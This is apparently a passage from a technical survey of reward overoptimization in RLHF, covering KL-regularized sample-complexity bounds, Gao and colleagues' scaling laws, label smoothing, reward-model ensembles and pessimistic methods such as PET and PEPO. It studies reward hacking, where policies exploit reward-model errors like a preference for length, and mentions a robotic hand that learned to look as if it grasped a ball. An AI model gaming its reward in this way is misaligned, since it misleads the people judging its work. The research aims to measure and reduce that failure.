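Wu and colleagues measure loss in the penalised objective, which is true reward minus (1/η)·KL. This objective is smooth near its maximum, so a small error in the reward shifts the policy slightly and causes a loss only on the order of the square of the error. The loss is at most η times the average squared reward error under some policy of the same form. Replacing that policy with the reference multiplies the bound by a factor that depends only on η, and the data determine the error under the reference if they cover the reference's own answers. Squared errors shrink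 like 1/n, so the loss does too, which is faster than the 1/√n in Zhu's theorem.

The required sample size grows exponentially with η. It contains the factor e^η, which is 2.7 at η = 1 and about 22,000 at η = 10. In the printed theorem for comparisons, the factor is larger because each comparison involves two answers. It is e^(2η+1), which is 20 at η = 1 and 1.3 billion at η = 10. Wu and colleagues leave open whether an exponential factor is necessary. In their simulations, the plain estimate did about as well as more elaborate methods. But the simulations used η = 1 and let the learner collect new comparisons as it went, so they did not test a weak penalty or a fixed data set.

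All of this is consistent with Theorem 3.9, in which the greedy policy keeps failing as n grows, because the two results have different goals. The four-answer example shows how much that difference matters. The table measures the same penalised policies against both goals, using the misleading estimate and the reference that imitates the data, again at n = 500.

| η | Loss in true reward, compared with answer 4 | Loss in the penalised goal |
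|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 0.26 |
| no penalty (limit) | 1.0 | 0.9 |

At η = 1, the best policy for the penalised goal also gives answers 1 and 2 more than 99% of the time. The misleading estimate does almost no damage by that standard, because the penalty leaves little room to do better or worse. As η grows, the penalised goal approaches true reward, and the same error does much more damage. The constant in Wu and colleagues' theorem also diverges, so the guarantee disappears in the limit that Theorem 3.9 covers.

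### Where pessimism still helps

Pessimism can remove the explicit exponential factor. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, subtract an uncertainty penalty from each estimated reward before applying the KL solution. The loss in the KL-penalised objective is again at most η times a squared error, averaged under a policy between the estimated and the true optimum. If the estimate never exceeds the true reward, that average is largest at the true optimum. The data therefore need to cover only the optimal policy, and the required sample size grows in proportion to η. They also prove that, for any method, the required sample size must include a coverage factor as a multiplier.

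This improvement is smaller than it looks in the worst case, because the optimal policy may give some answers e^η times as often as the reference does, which makes the coverage factor exponential in η. The factor is much smaller when the good answers are already common under the reference. If every answer that the optimal policy favours has a probability of at least 10% under the reference, the optimal policy can give none of them more than 10 times as often as the reference does, whereas e^η is about 22,000 at η = 10.

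Zhao and colleagues also study objectives that include a χ²-type penalty. For these, the plain estimate is enough, with no coverage factor, because the penalty keeps both the estimated and the true optimum close to the reference. Huang and colleagues need coverage because their objective is true reward alone.

Two papers from May 2026 examine how these results change as the penalty weakens. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) treats the case in which each of A answers to each of S prompts has its own reward. Let M be SA times the largest ratio between the optimal policy and the reference. Up to logarithmic factors, the pessimistic method loses ηM/n when η is below √(n/M), and √(M/n) when η is above it. Matching lower bounds show that no method can do much better in either range. With M = 100 and n = 10,000,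 and ignoring constants, the loss is 0.01 at η = 1, rises to 0.1 at η = 10 and then stays there. So for the pessimistic method, removing the penalty brings back the slower 1/√n rate but does not make the bound diverge.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, swap the two policies in the penalty. The resulting forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), mainly penalizes a policy for dropping answers that the reference policy gives. With pessimism, the required sample size is again proportional to η, but when the penalty is weak, a slower rate that does not depend on η applies. The sample size now scales with the square of the coverage ratio, and the lower bounds leave open whether the square is necessary.

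These bounds show that pessimism is sufficient, but they don't rule out the plain estimate doing just as well. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, November 2026) gives an instance in which it does not. The paper is about tasks with several steps, but the failure can occur with a single decision. In this instance, the reference policy covers the optimal policy up to a constant factor, and the number of other answers is roughly proportional to n, so each appears only rarely in the data. Once η times the largest possible total reward exceeds a constant multiple of log n, the plain estimate can lose a constant fraction of that total. This is probably because a few rare answers get high estimated rewards by luck, and a weak penalty lets the policy move to them. The pessimistic method discounts such answers and avoids the loss.

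The instance is consistent with the theorem of Wu and colleagues, whose bound grows with e^(2η) and the number of candidate rewards, both of which are large here. The bounds differ in their conditions as follows.

| Result | Method | What the data must cover | Dependence on η | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Plain estimate | The reference policy | Exponential | Comparisons |
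| Zhao and colleagues (2025), KL | Pessimistic | The optimal policy | Linear | Rewards, with an extension to comparisons |
| Zhao and colleagues (2025), χ²-type | Plain estimate | No condition beyond data from the reference | Linear | Rewards, with an extension to comparisons |
| Ji and colleagues | Pessimistic | The optimal policy | Linear, then none once the penalty is weak | Rewards |
| Zhao and colleagues (2026), forward KL | Pessimistic | The optimal policy | Linear, then none once the penalty is weak | Rewards |
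| Liu, failure | Plain estimate | The optimal policy (covered, yet the method fails) | Fails once η is of order log n, for a fixed reward range | Rewards |

The last column matters for RLHF, where labelers supply comparisons and nobody observes a reward. Pessimism has a guarantee for comparisons, but Liu's proof that the plain estimate fails applies only to observed rewards. Liu reports that Song and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that the plain estimate also fails for comparisons when the data cover only the optimal policy.

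## Do pessimistic methods reduce overoptimization in language models?

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true reward throughout training, and asking people for it is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, and it labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and recorded the gold score throughout.

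They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β·log d)

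where the constants α and β depend on the proxy. Under the first formula the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance.

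They also found that adding a KL penalty in reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the gold score a policy reached at a given KL divergence, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

This decline partly motivated Zhu and colleagues, and it resembles their four-answer example because in both, a policy moves towards answers that a fitted reward overrates. But the gold model always marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred, so the unlucky judgment behind Theorem 3.9 could not occur in Gao's data. Gao and colleagues also show that if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, a proxy may learn to reward length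 and keep doing so beyond the point where it helps. This is loosely a gap in coverage, so a penalty for uncertainty might help, but their experiments did not include one. The smallest proxies may also have been unable to represent the gold model's scores at all, which the 2023 theory assumes cannot happen.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version of the experiment to measure how the peak depends on the amount of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly like √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the growth were exactly proportional to √(log M), a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by only about 40%. The pattern also held when they added noise that reversed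 about a third of the labels.

Aouad and colleagues did not test pessimistic methods, but their theory implies a limit on them. In their model, the rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. No method of using the comparisons can then gain more than σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)) over the original policy. Pessimism could prevent the fall after the peak, but it could not raise the peak above this limit. The independence assumption is strong, however, because it means that comparisons provide no information about answers outside the data, whereas Zhu's linear features allow inferences about them.

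### Smoothing the labels

In *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024), Zhu and colleagues look for a training rule that has a similar effect to the pessimistic MLE but is easy to use with neural networks.

Their example has three answers with true rewards 1, 0 and 0. Labelers compare answers 1 and 2 a thousand times and answers 1 and 3 once. As in the four-answer example, the single judgment wrongly favors answer 3 with probability 0.27. The rewards have no upper limit here, so the MLE then makes answer 3 infinitely better than answer 1, and the greedy policy picks it and gets a reward of 0 instead of 1. If the judgment is correct, the estimated gap is infinite in the other direction, and the reward model's predictions for new comparisons are far too confident. Zhu and colleagues call this reward overfitting.

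Iterative Data Smoothing changes the labels during training. Each label starts at 1 for the answer that the labeler preferred. After every pass over the data, the rule moves the label towards the reward model's own prediction:

new label = (1 − s) · old label + s · predicted probability

The number s, between 0 and 1, sets the speed. At the start, the model rates all answers equally, so it predicts ½ for every pair. The estimated gap between two answers then changes at a speed proportional to their share of the comparisons, while the label changes at the same speed for every pair. The comparisons of answers 1 and 2 have 1,000 times as much influence as the single comparison of answers 1 and 3. With suitable speeds, the gap between answers 1 and 2 comes to match the observed win rate before the labels have changed much. For answers 1 and 3, the label drops to about ½ before the rewards have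 moved, and it then has little effect on them. Answer 3 stays near its starting value, answer 1 rises because of its many wins, and the greedy policy chooses correctly.

Developers often train reward models for a single pass over the data for a related reason. After one gradient step from equal rewards, an answer's estimated reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses, so the estimate cannot rise much for an answer that labelers saw only once.

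Smoothing works only if training stops in time. With unlimited data for every pair, the rule can settle only where all rewards are equal, so it eventually erases the well-measured differences too. Zhu and colleagues also propose a variant that can settle at the true rewards, but it did worse in their preliminary experiments.

Keeping a poorly measured reward near its starting value is also different from assuming the worst about it. Suppose that, in the four-answer example of Theorem 3.9, the single comparison of answers 2 and 3 is misleading and gradient descent fits the first two weights freely, starting from zero. Smoothing then leaves the first weight small but positive, so answer 1 still scores slightly above answer 4, and the greedy policy picks answer 1 and loses 1.0. The smoothing rule that fixes the 2024 example would therefore not fix this one from 2023.

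Zhu and colleagues tested the MLE, the pessimistic MLE and smoothing on the three-answer problem extended to 10 or 20 answers, with 60 comparisons. Only smoothing reached the best reward as the KL penalty weakened. Like the MLE, the pessimistic MLE overoptimized, which they tentatively attribute to the unbounded rewards. Their explanation is plausible because a finite penalty cannot offset an estimate that keeps growing, and the 2023 guarantee assumes bounded weights. However, they ran only one random seed and say the result depends heavily on the sample.

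Zhu, Jordan and Jiao used a 6-billion-parameter gold model and reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Unlike Gao's labels, theirs followed the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, so some were misleading. They trained a 125-million-parameter policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With the MLE reward, the gold score began to fall after a few thousand steps, while with smoothing it kept rising. For both methods they used the reward model with the lowest evaluation loss, so the MLE's worse result isn't simply due to training the reward model for too long. It is unclear whether the theory explains smoothing's success, because they set s = 0.7, which moves every label 70% of the way to the model's prediction in one update, whereas the analysis of well-measured pairs assumes that labels change slowly. They also didn't include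 the pessimistic MLE in this test.

### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a more direct substitute for a confidence set. Developers train several reward models, which should agree where the comparisons determine the reward and may disagree elsewhere. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Taking the lowest score for each answer is more cautious than the pessimistic MLE, which judges the whole policy by the single reward function that gives it the lowest average.

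Best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500 showed no overoptimization when it used the lowest score or the variance penalty. Using the plain average did lead to overoptimization when 25% of the labels were wrong. With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. The final gold score was always at least as good as with a single reward model.

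Training several large models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design that needs less, in which three linear output layers share one network. In experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this design reduced the overoptimization that appeared under ordinary PPO. But the layers all use the same network's features, so their outputs probably cannot differ on anything those features miss.

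Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking, another name for overoptimization, but don't eliminate it. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), Eisenstein's group found that the members of an ensemble can share failure modes, and that using the lowest score can work worse than using the average when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike. If every member overrates an answer by the same amount, their scores have zero variance and the penalty disappears.

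Hahami and colleagues show that the three combination rules are closely related. They imagine an adversary who can make the distribution of possible rewards worse, at a cost that grows with the KL divergence from the original distribution. If this cost has the same weight, 1/η, as the penalty on the policy, an answer's pessimistic reward is

−(1/η) · log(average of exp(−η·r))

where the average is over the ensemble. As η approaches zero, this becomes the plain average, and as η grows it approaches the lowest score. If the rewards are normally distributed with variance σ², it equals the average minus ησ²/2. A weaker KL penalty therefore calls for more pessimism about the reward, although using the same weight for both is a choice made for simplicity.

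The rules can differ a lot when the scores are not normally distributed. Suppose eight models give an answer a score of 2 and two give it −1, for an average of 1.4. At η = 1, the exact formula gives 0.43 and the variance rule gives 0.68. At η = 5, they give −0.68 and −2.2, so the variance rule's result is lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, which give poor estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five models. Their paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show which rule works best in training.

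### Training against an adversary

Other methods search for an unfavourable reward during training, without an ensemble. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from a game between a policy and an adversary, which chooses a reward that fits the comparisons but gives the policy a low score relative to a baseline policy. The baseline serves the same purpose as Zhu's reference vector.

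This contest turns into a simple training rule. Under certain conditions, the order of the two choices does not matter, so we can fix the reward r first and let the policy respond. With a KL penalty, the best response is the usual solution πᵣ, and its penalised value is (1/η)·log Z. The reward of a baseline answer a is

(1/η) · [log(πᵣ(a)/π₀(a)) + log Z]

Subtracting this from the policy's value cancels log Z and leaves −(1/η)·log πᵣ(a) plus a constant. The adversary therefore lowers the policy's relative value by making the baseline answer more probable. The log-probability term is the loss used in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate given answers. The complete rule adds this loss to DPO's.

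In an example from the paper, answers a, b and c have rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only comparison favours a over b. A model can minimise the DPO loss by never giving b, but the loss doesn't determine how the remaining probability is divided between a and c, so the model could give c half the time. The extra supervised loss prevents this if the baseline is the preferred answer, because it moves all the probability to a.

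Liu and colleagues prove that their method's true reward falls short of that of any policy the data cover by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the sample size. They assume that the true reward belongs to the model class and that the class has a property similar to convexity. Linear rewards have this property, but it is not obvious that large networks do. In tests on two series of models with about 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred the new method's answers to DPO's in 56% and 54% of 150 examples. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points, so these results alone are weak evidence of an improvement. Scores on two chat benchmarks were also higher, mostly by small margins.

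*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the reward model itself. Its method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats two steps. First, best-of-n sampling finds the answers that the current reward model rates highest. Then training lowers the scores of those answers relative to answers from a reference policy, while a second loss term keeps the model consistent with the comparisons. Best-of-n sampling makes this practical because it doesn't require training a new policy in each round.

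The PET experiments used TL;DR, a summarization data set, and models with 1 billion parameters. A larger language model judged the summaries against human ones. With best-of-64 sampling, PET raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. The table gives the win rates of policies trained with PPO and, in brackets, their KL divergence from the reference policy.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
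|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| PET | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward led to a collapse, but training on the PET reward did not. This is good evidence that PET removed errors that the policy would otherwise have exploited. The practical gain was small, since the best PET policy beat the policy trained on the ordinary reward with a KL penalty by only 0.6 percentage points. Xu and colleagues also prove a guarantee, but only for best-of-n policies. A best-of-64 policy has a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from the policy it samples from, so the guarantee does not cover the PPO policy, which has a divergence of 114.

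The same experiments included two earlier pessimistic methods, χPO (which uses a χ² penalty) and the method of Liu and colleagues. Their win rates were 39.2% and 34.0%, compared with 38.8% for DPO. On IMDB, where models continue film reviews and the researchers knew the true reward, PET scored 98.3, DPO 95.0, Liu's method 93.5 and χPO 92.8. So the gains reported in the papers that introduce pessimistic methods do not always appear in another group's tests.

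### An ensemble of policies

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) apply ensembles to DPO in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Their method, PEPO, addresses a weakness in the theory behind χPO and Liu's method. That theory assumes that developers know, at least approximately, the policy that produced the answers in the data, but developers often take those answers from other companies' models and cannot calculate how likely those models were to produce them.

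PEPO splits the comparisons into L parts and trains a separate policy on each, using small add-on modules instead of full copies of the network. The final policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest that any of these policies gives it, apart from a correction that puts the policies on a common scale. To sample from the final policy, the system draws an answer from one of the L policies and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives it, divided by the probability from the policy that produced it. For example, if the policy that produced the answer gives it probability 0.10 and the lowest probability from any policy is 0.02, the system accepts the answer 20% of the time. Sampling is slow when the policies disagree, so the main experiments apply an approximate rule token by token.

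The guarantee requires the data to give good coverage only of the policy used for comparison, but it holds only when each answer to each prompt has its own reward. It also requires more policies than the experiments used. For 1,000 prompts with 10 possible answers each and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 51 policies, whereas 2 or 3 worked best in practice. In larger ensembles of 7-billion-parameter models, each model had too little data and performance fell.

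Barla and colleagues trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a data set with answers from many language models. DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few epochs and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. At their best epochs, the pessimistic methods had these win rates:

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
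| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The PEPO paper reports that the method also performed well on Yi-34B, which has 34 billion parameters. This is a more demanding test than PET's, which used 1-billion-parameter policies, but Yi-34B is still far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

### Biased raters and rewards that the model cannot represent

All these methods guard against errors from too little data, but they protect much less against systematic errors in the labels. Suppose that labelers overrate a confident tone by 0.5 and otherwise follow the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. With more comparisons of this kind, the MLE converges to the biased reward, the confidence set shrinks around it, and the penalty gets smaller. Eventually the set excludes the true reward, and the pessimistic policy prefers a confident tone just as the greedy policy does.

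Zhu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge part of this problem. They identify the variance of human preference data as the source of overoptimization, but add that bias may also contribute. Tests with a gold model cannot show how much bias contributes, because the same model supplies the labels and defines the true reward. Gao and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their work, and mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Win rates judged by a language model have the same limitation if the judge shares the labelers' biases.

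A similar problem arises when the true reward lies outside the model class. The best-fitting reward can then be wrong even with unlimited data, and every member of an ensemble may make the same mistake. The guarantees of Zhu, Liu and Xu all assume that the true reward is in the class. Barla's analysis avoids the problem by giving every answer its own reward, but such a model can't generalise from one answer to another, which any reward model for language must do.

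Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, offer a partial reply. They trace overoptimization to reward models that rely on spurious features such as length. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a representation that keeps information useful for predicting preferences and discards as much of the rest as possible. During policy training, they penalise answers whose representations are far from those of the model before reward training. The distance they use is

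√((h − m)ᵀS⁻¹(h − m))

where h represents the answer, and m and S are the mean and covariance for the earlier model's answers. This has the same form as the penalty in the pessimistic MLE, with m as the reference vector, except that S describes the model's answers instead of the differences between compared answers. Miao and colleagues prove that their penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in this space. They also report that overoptimized answers consistently appeared as outliers there, across four language models and 15 data sets.

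This can help with spurious features that do not predict the labels. But if the labelers favour long answers, length does predict the labels, so InfoRM may keep it. The distance penalty could still stop the policy from writing answers far longer than usual, where Gao and colleagues expect a learned preference for length to do the most harm. It would not correct the labelers' bias among answers of ordinary length.
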